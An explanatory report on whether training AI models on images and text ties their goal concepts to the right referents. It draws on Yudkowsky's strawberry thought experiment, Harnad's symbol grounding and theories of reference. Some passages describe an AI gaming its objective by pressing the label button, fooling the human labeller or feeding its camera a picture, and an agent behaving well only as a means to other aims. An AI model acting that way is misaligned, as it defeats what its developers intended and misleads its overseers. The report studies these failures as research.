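# Does training on images make an AI model's goal concepts refer to the right things?

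## The question, and what grounding and reference mean

An AI system that acts on instructions needs some internal way of telling whether it has done what someone asked. A system told to fetch a strawberry, for example, needs a representation that separates outcomes with a strawberry from those without. The representation may pick out the wrong things, and the system may pursue something other than what it picks out. Both worries have become more practical since developers began to train large models on photographs, video and robot movements as well as text. In text-only training data, the word "strawberry" appears only with other words, while training data with images can also include pictures of strawberries. People disagree about whether the pictures tie the word to the fruit, and whether they make an objective about strawberries harder to confuse with something else, though both effects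 are natural to expect.

### A strawberry on a pedestal

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a thought experiment in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (2016). Developers want an AI to put a strawberry on the pedestal in front of its webcam, and they teach it by example. User1 places various objects, some of them strawberries, in front of the webcam, both on and off the pedestal. User2 watches and presses a button whenever she sees what looks to her like a strawberry on the pedestal, which labels that case as a positive instance. After training, the AI can produce its own objects and put them in the room, and the developers want those objects to be actual strawberries.

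A series of causes connects the strawberry to its label. A farm grows the strawberry, User1 carries it to the pedestal, and light bounces off it. Some of the light reaches the webcam, which turns it into a pattern of pixels. Some reaches User2's eyes, and she judges that she is looking at a strawberry and presses the button. The AI receives only the pixels and the button signal, not the strawberry, which is an earlier cause of both.

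During training these links nearly always occur together, so a learner could settle on almost any of them and still sort the examples well. They no longer reliably occur together once the AI can act on the room.

| What the AI's concept picks out | What would satisfy it with no strawberry on the pedestal |
|---|---|
| Things that come from strawberry farms | A crate or a handful of leaves from the farm |
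| Things that look like strawberries | A realistic plastic strawberry |
| A certain kind of webcam image | A picture, or a monitor, in front of the lens |
| User2's belief that she sees a strawberry | Anything that fools her, or that alters her brain |
| The press of the button | A small robot that runs over and presses it |

The case of the picture in front of the lens has a page of its own. What a teacher means to convey by showing the AI a strawberry, writes Yudkowsky, in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, is that one of the causes of these pixels is a strawberry. An AI could learn instead that pixels in this arrangement are a strawberry, and its goal would then concern its own camera feed. (He also argues that, for a sufficiently capable learner, the button press fits the labels better than the strawberry does.)

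Yudkowsky deliberately keeps the example small in *Goal-concept identification*. He leaves out whether the AI mugs somebody to get the strawberry, what side effects its plan has, how to specify the whole of human value, and what philosophers might say "strawberry" ought to mean. The remaining task is to convey a concept that separates edible strawberries from plastic ones, and nontoxic from poisonous ones, well enough for an errand. He assumes people have a good enough sense of what counts, as long as nobody is deliberately trying to fool them. That condition matters because an AI that makes its own objects may come up with one that fools people.

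### Two questions

In philosophy, reference is the relation between a representation and the thing it is about, which is called the referent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) gives the example of the name "Barack Obama", which refers to the man. It also allows that concepts, mental maps and pictures can refer. This wider use is needed for AI because the thing that refers, if anything does, may be a pattern of activity inside a network.

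A goal concept is the internal representation a system uses to tell which outcomes meet its objective. A proxy is something that coincides with the intended target in training but may not do so later. If the target is a strawberry, looking like a strawberry is a proxy, and so is causing User2 to press the button.

These terms let us ask what a concept refers to separately from whether the system pursues it. Two AIs might each put a plastic strawberry on the pedestal for different reasons. In the first AI, the concept the developers would label "strawberry" covers anything red, seeded and roughly heart-shaped. That AI has pursued its concept faithfully, but the concept refers to the wrong things. The second AI has a concept that covers real strawberries and nothing else, and if asked, it would correctly report that the object is plastic. But training has shaped it to bring about button presses,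 and a plastic strawberry gets the button pressed. Its strawberry concept refers to the right things but doesn't determine what it does.

The two failures need different repairs. More varied pictures of strawberries, including fakes labeled as fakes, might improve the concept of the AI that cannot tell plastic from fruit. The other AI can already tell them apart, so it doesn't need pictures to teach it the difference. The same distinction applies to much larger objectives. A system could predict very accurately what people will approve of without trying to achieve it.

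A system's behaviour may not reveal whether it has a failure, or which one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that as AI agents grow more capable, good behaviour becomes weaker evidence that they share their developers' aims, because an agent with other aims may find good behaviour useful for reaching them. The paper describes the current evidence for deliberate scheming by AI systems as limited and often anecdotal. But good behaviour can mislead even without scheming. The AI that pursues button presses behaves as intended for as long as real strawberries are the easiest way to get those presses.

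### Harnad's dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out the question of reference in AI in his 1990 paper *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. He was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. A person can read such symbols as standing for horses or stones, but Harnad argued that this meaning comes from the reader's head, as it does with ink in a book. He wanted to know how the symbols could have meanings of their own.

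Harnad's illustration is a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. A learner who knows no Chinese looks up one string of characters and finds only more strings to look up. Someone who already speaks another language might make some progress, with great difficulty, by drawing on that language and on experience of the world, as people do when they decipher ancient scripts and secret codes. Harnad thinks the task is impossible for a learner who has no first language and nothing but the dictionary. He holds that a purely symbolic program is in that position, because its symbols lead only to other symbols and never to the things they refer to, such as horses.

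The standard reply from defenders of symbolic AI was that symbols get their meaning once someone connects the program to the world in the right way. Harnad thought they badly underestimated how hard this is. He considered finding the right way to connect a symbol to its objects nearly the whole problem of explaining cognition.

Harnad proposes grounding words in perception. When someone looks at a horse, it casts a shape on the retina, and the mind forms an analog copy of that shape, which he calls an iconic representation. Comparing these copies lets a person judge whether two sights are alike or different, but not name what they see, because the copies are too numerous and blend into one another. Naming requires what he calls a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from things one might mistake for them. The word "horse" is attached to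 this categorical representation. Once enough words are grounded this way, people can use them to define new ones. Harnad's example is "zebra", which he defines by combining "horse" and "stripes". A person who had learned to identify horses and stripes, but had never seen a zebra, could recognise one at first sight from this description.

Harnad used neural networks to explain how anyone learns the right features. A network would receive the sensory copies along with feedback about their names, and would adjust its weights until it identified them correctly. User1 and User2 do something close to this with their strawberries, and two of Harnad's qualifications apply to them as well. First, the network learns whatever features separate the category from the confusable alternatives it has been shown so far, so Harnad calls the result provisional. A network trained only to tell strawberries from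 lemons and scarves would not have been trained to rule out plastic strawberries. Second, Harnad denies that a sensory copy means anything by itself, any more than the image in a camera does. He holds that meaning also requires the names to combine by rule into propositions.

### Five things called grounding

Today's language models compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers learned from statistical patterns in text, rather than following hand-written rules for symbols. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) think Harnad's worry still applies, because numbers can be connected only to other numbers, just as symbols can be connected only to other symbols. They also found that researchers often mean quite different things by "grounding" a model, and they sorted these uses into five kinds.

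Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing in the world that it is about. The word "Paris" is connected in this way to the city, and so, arguably, is a map of Paris. Sensorimotor grounding connects a word or concept to representations of sight, sound and movement within the same system, as when the concept "football" is linked to the look of a pitch, the sound of a boot striking the ball and the motion of kicking. Relational grounding connects words to other words. Part of learning "bachelor", for example, is learning how it relates to "unmarried" and "male". Communicative grounding is what people do in conversation to make sure they have understood one another, such as asking a speaker to rephrase an ambiguous remark. Epistemic grounding connects language to a store of information. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of MYCIN, a 1970s program that took a patient's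 symptoms and searched a base of medical rules and facts to suggest which blood infection the patient might have. Product documentation still uses the word "grounding" in roughly this sense. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview*, a July 2026 page about a model for robots, lists "search grounding" and "grounding with Google Maps" in its table of features.

Of the five kinds of grounding, only referential grounding concerns reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue for this by elimination, beginning with sensorimotor grounding, Harnad's own solution. Sensorimotor grounding ties one representation to another, such as a word to a stored image or, in a neural network, one vector to another. It doesn't explain what makes the image an image of anything. If someone answers that the image resembles its object, Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the explanation then depends on resemblance, and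 the account still has to show how resemblance makes the image about the object.

In their view, relational grounding is also inadequate, because indefinitely many networks of words could be equally coherent, and nothing inside a network determines which one fits the world. Two speakers who calibrate their words rely on each already meaning something by them, and a program that consults a knowledge base relies on its entries already having meaning. In each case, representations are linked only to other representations, as they are for the learner with the dictionary, so the connection to the world has to come from elsewhere.

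At least one opponent accepts this step in the argument. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, believes that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved, but agrees that referential grounding is the only one of the five kinds that connects to things in the world.

The distinction matters for image training because it is easy to switch between senses of "ground" when claiming that pictures ground a model. This report uses "cross-modal grounding" for training that ties a model's representations of words to images, video, sound or action. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's terms, such training produces sensorimotor grounding. Whether it also gives the model's concepts the right referents depends on what fixes reference, and theories of reference differ on whether that is description, causal history or selection.

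### What the models take in and put out

A text-only language model takes in text and puts out text. Software cuts the input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and the model represents each token as a vector. It then estimates how probable every possible next token is. During training, an algorithm compares that estimate with the token that came next and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable in that context. As a result, tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Such a model could take in a typed instruction about the pedestal, or a written description of what is on it, and reply with a plan, but it could not take in the webcam image.

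A vision-language model takes in text and images, and sometimes video, and often outputs text. For Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google lists text, images, video and audio as inputs and text as the only output. Other vision-language models generate pictures from a written prompt. One training method uses a large collection of captioned images and trains the model to predict whether a given image and caption are paired in the collection. The model learns to represent images and captions with related content as nearby vectors in a shared space. A vision-language model that outputs text can answer in words when shown the webcam image and asked whether there is a strawberry on the pedestal, but it cannot put one there.

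According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), developers build a vision-language-action model by taking a vision-language model that has already learned from internet data and training it further to produce robot actions. The term dates from RT-2, a system that wrote actions as text tokens, which made moving an arm similar in form to writing a sentence. Xie and Alanwar (2026) observe in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* that most models that handle several kinds of input turn images, audio and robot actions into tokens before the central language network processes them.

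The model card for Gemini Robotics On-Device (Google DeepMind, 2026) gives a typical specification. The model takes in text, images such as the robot's view of its surroundings, and numbers that describe the state of the robot's body, and it outputs numbers that specify the robot's actions. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) describes how these models work in rounds. The model processes the latest camera images and produces a batch of typically 10 to 50 future actions, the robot carries them out, and the model processes new images. The instruction stays fixed for the whole task. Coelho Mollo and Millière, returning to their argument on the Brains Blog, single these models out because their training couples perception and action with success at a task. If told to put a strawberry on the pedestal, a model of this type could move the robot's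 arm towards a punnet, close the gripper on whatever its cameras and training led it to select, and set that object down in front of the webcam.

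## What a text-only model's concepts refer to

A language model trained only on text can answer questions about strawberries, often very well. Philosophers disagree about whether anything in the model refers to strawberries, because they disagree about what determines what a concept refers to. If text alone can connect a concept to the fruit, training on images may sharpen the concept, but it isn't what makes the concept about strawberries. Otherwise, it remains an open question whether images can provide that connection.

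Philosophers developed the three main theories of reference with people in mind, long before language models existed. They argued mostly about proper names, and the differences between the theories are still easiest to see there.

### Reference by description

Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell held versions of the view that a name refers to whatever fits the description its users associate with it. As Koch states the view in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, competent users associate every name with a description that fits only the thing named, or at least fits it best. "Barack Obama" refers to Obama because what people have learned about him from television, newspapers and conversation is true of him and not of Hillary Clinton.

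People know different things about the same man, however. John Searle's cluster version allows for this because a name refers to whatever has most of a bundle of properties, or the most important ones. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, an essay on names in chatbot output, uses the example of Aristotle. One speaker knows that he taught Alexander, another that he was the most famous philosopher from Stagira, and a third has only seen his name on a syllabus as the author of the Nicomachean Ethics. All three refer to the same man because each knows part of the same bundle.

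The theory is attractive mainly because it explains how people refer to things they have never encountered. Koch thinks it doesn't work for a text-only model, even though such a model can produce almost any description people associate with strawberries. The theory requires whoever uses a word to know the description, and he assumes that models have no mental states and so know nothing. Even a model that could know things would have no way to tell which facts about Obama fix the reference of his name and which are merely true of him, though most people would struggle with that too. Harnad's dictionary raises a more basic difficulty, since "a red fruit with seeds on the outside" picks out strawberries only for someone whose words "red" and "seed" already refer.

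Saul Kripke argued that the description theory is wrong about people as well, because speakers who are ignorant or mistaken about a thing still manage to refer to it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give their own version of his argument. Luke, who is taking a logic class, has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke then texts a friend that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. The only substantial description he associates with "Peano" fits Gödel, so on the description theory his "Peano" refers to Gödel and his message is true. But his message seems to be a plainly false claim about Peano. Ignorance is also a problem for the theory, since many people know only that Cicero was a Roman orator, which fits many other men,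 yet they refer to Cicero when they use his name.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a better description, such as "the man whose contemporaries called him Peano", wouldn't explain Luke's reference either. They vary the story so that the contemporaries of both men called them "Georg Kreisel", and the names "Peano" and "Gödel" came later. Luke would still be talking about Peano, even though the description wouldn't fit him. Luke could fall back on "the man my community calls Peano", which does fit, but only because of how the community uses the name. The debate continues, and Koch notes that some philosophers answer Kripke by changing the kind of description involved, while others think a version of the theory follows from assumptions its critics share.

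### Reference by role in reasoning

A related view, conceptual role semantics, drops the requirement that a description fit something in the world. On this view, a word gets its meaning from the role its concept plays in a person's reasoning and in guiding their actions. Piantadosi and Hill, who defend language models on these grounds, think a model can learn much of this role from the relations among words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, discuss the word "and" as the view's best case. Someone who infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers each of A and B from "A and B", means conjunction by "and". A model whose text follows the same rules would seem to mean conjunction too.

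Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the same pattern describes an electronic AND gate, whose two values might stand for on and off or for bright and dim. The pattern is conjunction only if A and B are already statements that can be true or false, and they deny that a model's sentences can be either. Coelho Mollo and Millière, however, allow that a model could have all the meaning required for words like "and", which don't name anything in the world.

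Coelho Mollo and Millière are stricter about words for things. In an experiment they describe, Patel and Pavlick showed the text-trained model GPT-3 how some colour words match numerical codes for mixtures of red, green and blue, then asked it for the codes of colour words it hadn't been shown. It did well, which suggests that text had taught it an arrangement of colour words much like the arrangement of the colours themselves. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think this makes the model's "red" about red. Anyone can find a mapping between two sets of items if they look for one, so a matching arrangement doesn't by itself show what the vectors represent.

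Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, draws a stronger conclusion from such matches. Researchers have aligned the vectors that models learn from different languages closely enough to extract bilingual dictionaries without any translated examples. He argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only syntax or relations among words. He credits them with "weak reference", which is reference to a representation of the world rather than to the world itself. Because weak reference links one representation to another, it falls short of the referential grounding that a goal about strawberries needs.

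### Naming chains and Twin Earth

In Kripke's alternative account, someone first fixes a name's reference, either by applying it to a thing that is present or by stipulating that it will stand for whatever fits a certain description. Other people then learn the name and pass it on. In Kripke's example, Richard Feynman's parents name him and talk about him to their friends, and the name spreads from there. A speaker at the far end of the chain can refer to Feynman even if he can't remember where he heard the name and can't tell Feynman from another physicist, Murray Gell-Mann.

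Kripke extended the account to natural kinds. In an example he admitted was artificial, people first name gold by applying the word to the substance that almost all the items in front of them are made of. They needn't know what that substance is.

Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment is the best-known argument that something outside the speaker's head helps to fix reference. It describes a planet that is like Earth in every way that people can observe. Its inhabitants speak what sounds like English and use "water" for the clear liquid in their rivers, but that liquid is a compound Putnam calls XYZ, not H2O. At a time when nobody on either planet knows any chemistry, a speaker on Earth and a speaker on Twin Earth have matching beliefs about what they call water and draw the same inferences from the word.

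Even so, the two words refer to different liquids. A speaker on Earth could truthfully say that Twin Earth has no water, only something that looks and tastes like it, and a speaker on Twin Earth could truthfully say the same about Earth. Since the speakers' beliefs match, something else must explain the difference. Mandelkern and Linzen attribute it to each word's history, which involves H2O on one planet and XYZ on the other. When chemists later worked out water's composition, they discovered what the word already referred to rather than giving it a new meaning.

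Suppose, in the thought experiment, that engineers trained one model on everything written on Earth in that period and another on everything written on Twin Earth. The texts could be identical, and with the same starting point and settings, the two models would end up with identical weights. On the causal-historical theory, "water" would still refer to H2O in the first model's output and to XYZ in the second's. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a similar case to object to another defence of language models. They imagine a language with English grammar but wildly different meanings, and point out that a model trained on it would learn the same weights as one trained on English, so meaning seems to make no difference to the model. A defender of the causal-historical theory can reply that speakers on Earth and Twin Earth are in the same position as the two models. Either way, nobody could learn which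 liquid a model's word refers to by examining its weights alone.

### Can a model borrow a word?

In an example from Mandelkern and Linzen, Luke makes a false claim about Peano after reading a sentence. He says, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Some ants at a picnic happen to wander into a pattern in the sand that looks like the same words, but they haven't claimed anything. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model that was trained on the sentence Luke read, and that produces the same words as he did, is more like Luke or more like the ants.

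Mandelkern and Linzen argue that Luke differs from the ants because his word has a history that runs back through other people's use of it to Peano himself. The strings in a model's training data have such a history too, because they come from people who used "Peano" to refer to Peano. The model's word could therefore inherit its reference from theirs, whether or not the model has any access to that history. A sceptic would still group the model with the ants, because it has had no contact with Peano, can't tell him from Gödel, and has only ever received strings of symbols. But Luke can't tell the two men apart either, and he has only one false sentence to go on.

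This works only if the model belongs to the speech community in the right way. Mandelkern and Linzen think the ordinary way models converse supports the view that they do, though they don't claim to have proved it. They end with Izzy, an imagined person isolated from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, whose only contact with the world is a screen of text. If Izzy learned to send sensible messages, most people would presumably accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano. The case makes it hard to insist that a word can refer only if its user has seen or touched things. It shows less about models, because Izzy has a human mind and can presumably intend to use words as other people do.

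Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that history alone doesn't ground reference, even for people. He relies on an account in which explaining why one thing happened and not another means citing a difference between the two cases. For example, only people with untreated syphilis develop the disease paresis, though most of them don't. If John develops paresis and José and Maryan don't, his untreated syphilis still explains why, because they didn't have it.

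History passes this test when someone asks why "water" refers to H2O and not to XYZ, because only H2O figures in the history of the word on Earth. It fails when someone asks why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Every sample of water that anyone ever named or talked about contained oxygen, so the history of the word leads back to both. Ostertag considers whether deference to chemists could settle the matter, on the grounds that chemists reserve the word for pure H2O. But chemists also ask for a glass of drinking water, and even in the laboratory what they count as water depends on the experiment. "Strawberry" has the same trouble, since every strawberry anyone ever pointed to was also a fruit and a plant product. (This is close to what philosophers call the qua problem, and pictures face it as well.)

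People's word "water" refers to water, so people must be adding something to the word's bare history. A natural candidate is what the first users had in mind, which was a liquid and not one of its ingredients. If so, later speakers may not have to add it again, and the argument about oxygen weakens the idea of borrowing less than it first seems to. Ostertag points out that, for Kripke, a person who borrows a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has not borrowed it in this sense. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models could have such intentions, or if reference didn't require them, but he doubts that either is the case.

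Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the fullest case that models lack the necessary intentions. In their example, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck there. Her statement is false because what she meant determines which kind of bat she was talking about. More generally, they argue, any string of sounds or letters could belong to countless possible languages, and only a speaker's beliefs and intentions, even unspoken ones, can tie it to one of them. In their view, a model trained to predict tokens has at most beliefs about tokens. The same kind of network could process amino acid sequences or a fish's brain activity, and nothing in it marks its vectors as standing for words. Readers supply the meaning of its output, as they might with the ants' trail.

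Their weakest supporting claim is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whatever the word means. That may be true of the vector a model starts from, but the vector changes as the model processes the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a study of the language model BERT in which the vectors for an ambiguous word formed a separate cluster for each sense. So models can use context to distinguish the animal from the sports bat, but it doesn't follow that they intend to talk about either.

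Koch grants for the sake of argument that models have no intentions, but still thinks they can borrow names. He separates learning a name from using it later. People say "Obama" more or less automatically, without forming a new intention each time, so later uses require only that the speaker not intend to depart from earlier usage. A system with no intentions trivially meets that condition. Learning a name also requires something to keep future use in line with past use. An intention does this in people, and Koch argues that training does it in models, because developers build them to use words as the training text does. Kripke wanted to rule out cases like hearing the name "Napoleon" and giving it to a pet aardvark, and a model trained this way doesn't decide to rename anything. Koch extends his conclusion to "water" and "tiger", and to social terms such as "money".

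*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* disputes this account of training. It argues that a model processes people's writing as data on which words tend to follow which, much as a researcher might count the occurrences of "and" in philosophy books without considering what Kant meant. The essay relies partly on ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which is poor evidence, but the point about word sequences doesn't depend on it. The essay still concludes that a model's sentences can be true or false. It argues that the designers' intention for the model to give true and relevant answers is enough, just as a thermostat can display the correct temperature without intending anything itself.

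Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject the idea that words refer to things through their causal history. They are internalists, who explain meaning by what goes on in the minds of speakers and hearers. On their view, people refer to things, while words on a page only prompt a reader's mind to produce an interpretation. They also argue that causal histories suit only names and words for natural kinds. Such histories don't explain what "here" or "now" would refer to in a model's output, or what a word like "democracy" could be traced back to. They suggest that a model's summary of research on electrons can be about electrons, and so can be checked, without the model referring to anything.

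One of their examples is a weaker objection than they intend. They ask whether a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happened to spell out sentences would have any philosophical significance, and consider the answer obvious. Mandelkern and Linzen could agree that this model's words don't refer, because nobody has ever used the ant trails to refer to anything. The restriction to names and natural kinds is a more serious objection, though "strawberry" is among the words for which borrowing reference is most plausible.

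### Selected for carrying information

Selection theories start with states inside a system. The theories differ in detail, but Coelho Mollo and Millière draw two conditions from them.

The first condition is that the state carries information about the thing through a correlation with a causal basis, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. This isn't enough, since such correlations are everywhere and smoke doesn't by itself represent fire. It also doesn't explain how a representation can be wrong. The second condition is therefore that evolution or learning selected the state for carrying that information, which gives it a function it can fail to perform. For example, natural selection favoured certain neurons in the visual part of the brain because they respond to edges. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene.

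A text-only model has no direct causal contact with strawberries, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think it can meet the condition about information indirectly. Strawberries affect people, and people write about them, so patterns in the text carry information about strawberries. Similarly, most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said, yet their thoughts still refer to it.

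The condition about selection is harder to meet. Training to predict the next token rewards a model for matching the text, whether or not the text matches the world. A model that predicts "strawberries are blue" succeeds if the passage continues that way. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that this training gives a model links among words, but doesn't by itself give its internal states the function of representing the world.

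Coelho Mollo and Millière think that fine-tuning with human feedback can add what is missing. Developers choose prompts that tend to produce bad answers, including factual questions with only one true answer, and the model answers each prompt several times. People rank the answers by standards such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Developers use the rankings to train a second model to predict how people would rank any answer, and adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Since one of the standards is truth, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the model acquires the function of producing statements that match the world. When it states a falsehood, it has failed at something it was trained to do, and so it misrepresents. The model can have this function even if it often fails, just as prey animals can have the function of detecting predators even though they regularly react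 to ones that aren't there, because a false alarm harms them less than a missed predator.

A model that hasn't had this fine-tuning might acquire such a function briefly. The examples of colour codes in Patel and Pavlick's prompts set a standard of correctness that depends on the colours, but what the model learns from them doesn't last beyond the prompt. Coelho Mollo and Millière also conclude that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

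Søgaard finds an awkward consequence in their view. Suppose a model is already so good that fine-tuning leaves it unchanged. Their view implies that the fine-tuned model's states would refer, but that those of an identical copy that skipped fine-tuning would not. Any theory that makes reference depend on history has this problem. The two identical models from Earth and Twin Earth also differ in reference only because their histories differ.

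A more practical problem is that the people ranking answers can only go by what they believe to be true, so training rewards their mistakes. The history of selection therefore fits the function of producing statements that raters accept at least as well as the function of producing true ones. User2's button in Yudkowsky's example has the same weakness. Even if the function is truth, it belongs primarily to the model's answers. Someone would still have to show that a particular internal state helped to produce true answers by carrying information about strawberries rather than about something that usually goes with them.

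### The borrowed word and the state behind it

The debate about borrowing concerns the words in a model's output. Mandelkern and Linzen, like Koch, leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything. We can ignore that question when deciding whether a chatbot's sentence about Peano is false, but it matters a great deal if the system has a goal, because a goal concept is an internal state, regardless of what the system's words publicly mean.

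In another of Putnam's examples, many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet they refer to elms when they say "elm", because their community uses the word that way and they defer to people who know trees. Suppose one of them promises to cut down the elm at the bottom of the garden, where a beech also grows. The word "elm" in the promise still refers to elms, but which tree they cut down depends on whether they can recognise an elm or think to ask someone who can. An AI system that acts without asking can rely only on its own concept.

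Words can refer even when nothing inside the device that produces them refers to anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* is meaningful because the copier preserves what Carson wrote. This doesn't require the copier to have a concept of anything in the book. They deny that language models preserve meaning in this way. Koch argues that training does preserve it, but even if he is right, his argument wouldn't show that a model has an internal state that refers to strawberries.

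On the selection theory, an internal state shaped only by next-token prediction would at best represent facts about text, such as where the word "strawberry" is likely to appear. If developers built a goal on such a state, and the system learned about the pedestal only from a written log, a log entry reporting a strawberry could satisfy the goal whether or not the pedestal held one. The same system could write "I will put a strawberry on the pedestal", and on Koch's view the word "strawberry" would refer to the fruit.

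One version of the causal-historical theory does make reference depend on what is inside the system. Gareth Evans proposed that a name refers to the main causal source of the information a speaker associates with it. Koch suggests that in a model this information could be the stored statistics about which words surround the name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that not everything with a cause represents its cause. They also object that many names are shared. Millions of people are called Muhammad, so either no single person is the main source of what a model has stored under that name, or a famous boxer is. If it is the boxer, then a chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score is referring to the boxer. The word "strawberry" mostly avoids the problem of shared names, but the first objection still applies. So does Ostertag's, since many things besides the fruit influence what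 people write about strawberries.

The verdicts below are for a model trained on text alone, including one that developers have fine-tuned with human feedback.

| Theory | Does the word "strawberry" in its output refer to strawberries? | Does the internal state behind the word? |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Only if the words in the associated descriptions already refer | Only on the same condition, which more text doesn't meet |
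| Conceptual role | Left open; the word has meaning through its links with other words | Left open |
| Causal-historical | Yes for Koch, and plausibly for Mandelkern and Linzen; doubtful for Ostertag | Not established by borrowing; possibly, on Evans's version |
| Selection | Yes, if the state behind it does | Not from next-token prediction alone; Coelho Mollo and Millière think fine-tuning for truthful answers can achieve it |

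## What training on images and text changes inside a model

Developers commonly add pictures to a model's training in two ways. In both, a picture can change the model only through the loss, the number that training reduces, so the loss limits what the model can learn from the pictures.

### Matching pictures with captions

Models that learn which pictures and captions belong together do so by contrastive training. One network, the image encoder, produces the vectors for pictures, and another, the text encoder, produces those for captions. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. For a batch of N pairs, the training program computes a similarity s_ij between every picture i and every caption j. This is usually the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The loss is

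L = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ]

The fraction is the probability the model gives to picture i's own caption, out of all N captions in the batch. The temperature τ is a small positive number, and lowering it exaggerates differences in similarity. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the right caption approaches 1 for every picture. Developers usually also compute the loss for matching each caption to a picture, and average the two results.

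Suppose a batch contains a photograph of strawberries captioned "strawberries" and a photograph of a bus captioned "a bus". Each photograph has a similarity of 0.9 with its own caption and 0.1 with the other, and τ is 0.1. For the strawberries, exp(0.9/0.1) is about 8,103 and exp(0.1/0.1) is about 2.7. The right caption therefore gets a probability of 8,103/(8,103 + 2.7), or about 0.9997, whose negative logarithm is about 0.0003. The result for the bus is the same, so the loss for the batch is also about 0.0003. If all the similarities had been equal, the loss would have been log 2, or about 0.69.

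The loss depends only on the similarities, so any feature that produces the same similarities gives the same loss. Suppose every strawberry photograph in the collection shows something red among leaves, and no other photograph does. An image encoder that detected "red among leaves" would then have the same loss as one that detected strawberries.

A photograph of tomatoes on the vine, captioned "tomatoes", would change this. An encoder that detected only "red among leaves" would give the strawberry photograph the same similarity with both captions. If that similarity were 0.9, the right caption's probability would drop to just under a half, and the loss would jump to about 0.69. To lower the loss again, the encoder would need a feature that separates the two fruits. Harnad called learned categories provisional in this sense. A photograph of plastic strawberries would help only if its caption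 differed from those of the real ones.

### Feeding pictures into a language model

The other common design joins a vision model to a language model, both already trained. The vision model cuts a picture into patches and produces a vector for each one. A small network called an adapter, often a linear map, converts these into the kind of vector the language model uses for tokens. The language model then processes the picture's vectors along with any text and predicts the next token. LLaVA, an openly available vision-language model, works this way.

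Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Write h for the vector that represents the picture and the text so far, and w_v for the vector of token v. If y is the correct token, the loss is

−h·w_y + log Σ_v exp(h·w_v)

The contrastive loss for one picture splits the same way, into −s_ii/τ + log Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ). In both losses, the first term rewards a match with the right answer, and the second penalises matches with all the candidates, which are captions in CLIP and tokens in LLaVA. The feature "red among leaves" does just as well here as long as it predicts the word "strawberry" in training. The designs also overlap in practice, because LLaVA normally takes its vision model from CLIP.

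In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) tested what the paired examples contribute. They built a version of LLaVA whose vision model had learned to classify photographs but had never trained on captions. They then removed a few concepts, such as pizza and umbrellas, from the paired training data. Both halves of the system still had these concepts, since the vision model could classify pizzas and the language model could write about them.

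The combined model named the missing object in only 21.5% of test photographs, against 87.3% for a model trained on the full data. (The 95% confidence interval for the first figure is wide, about 12% to 33%, because there were so few concepts.) Smaller models did worse, at 1.2% against 84.0%. When Gideoni and colleagues showed the LLaVA model a pizza, it described a large, round pie with a crust. Harnad's learner could recognise a zebra at first sight by combining "horse" and "stripes", but this model mostly failed to name an object from the parts it described. Much of the link between pictures and words seems to come from examples of the particular concept, but some of it appears to carry over from other concepts, since the model was still right 21.5% of the time.

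### What pictures and captions share

In *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023) derive mathematically what encoders keep and discard in contrastive training. They assume that hidden factors generate each picture and its text. Content factors (c) are always the same in both. Style factors (s) appear in both but sometimes differ. The remaining factors belong to the picture alone (m₁) or to the text alone (m₂). The picture is then a function f₁(c, s, m₁), and the text is f₂(c, s̃, m₂), where s̃ is the text's version of the style.

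Daunhawer and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, encoders that minimise an idealised loss recover the content and nothing else. The ordinary loss approaches this one as the number of mismatched pairs grows. One part of the idealised loss is the distance between the vectors of a picture and its text, which can reach zero only if neither vector depends on anything that may differ between the picture and the text. The other part falls as the vectors spread out, so the encoders do best by keeping everything that never differs.

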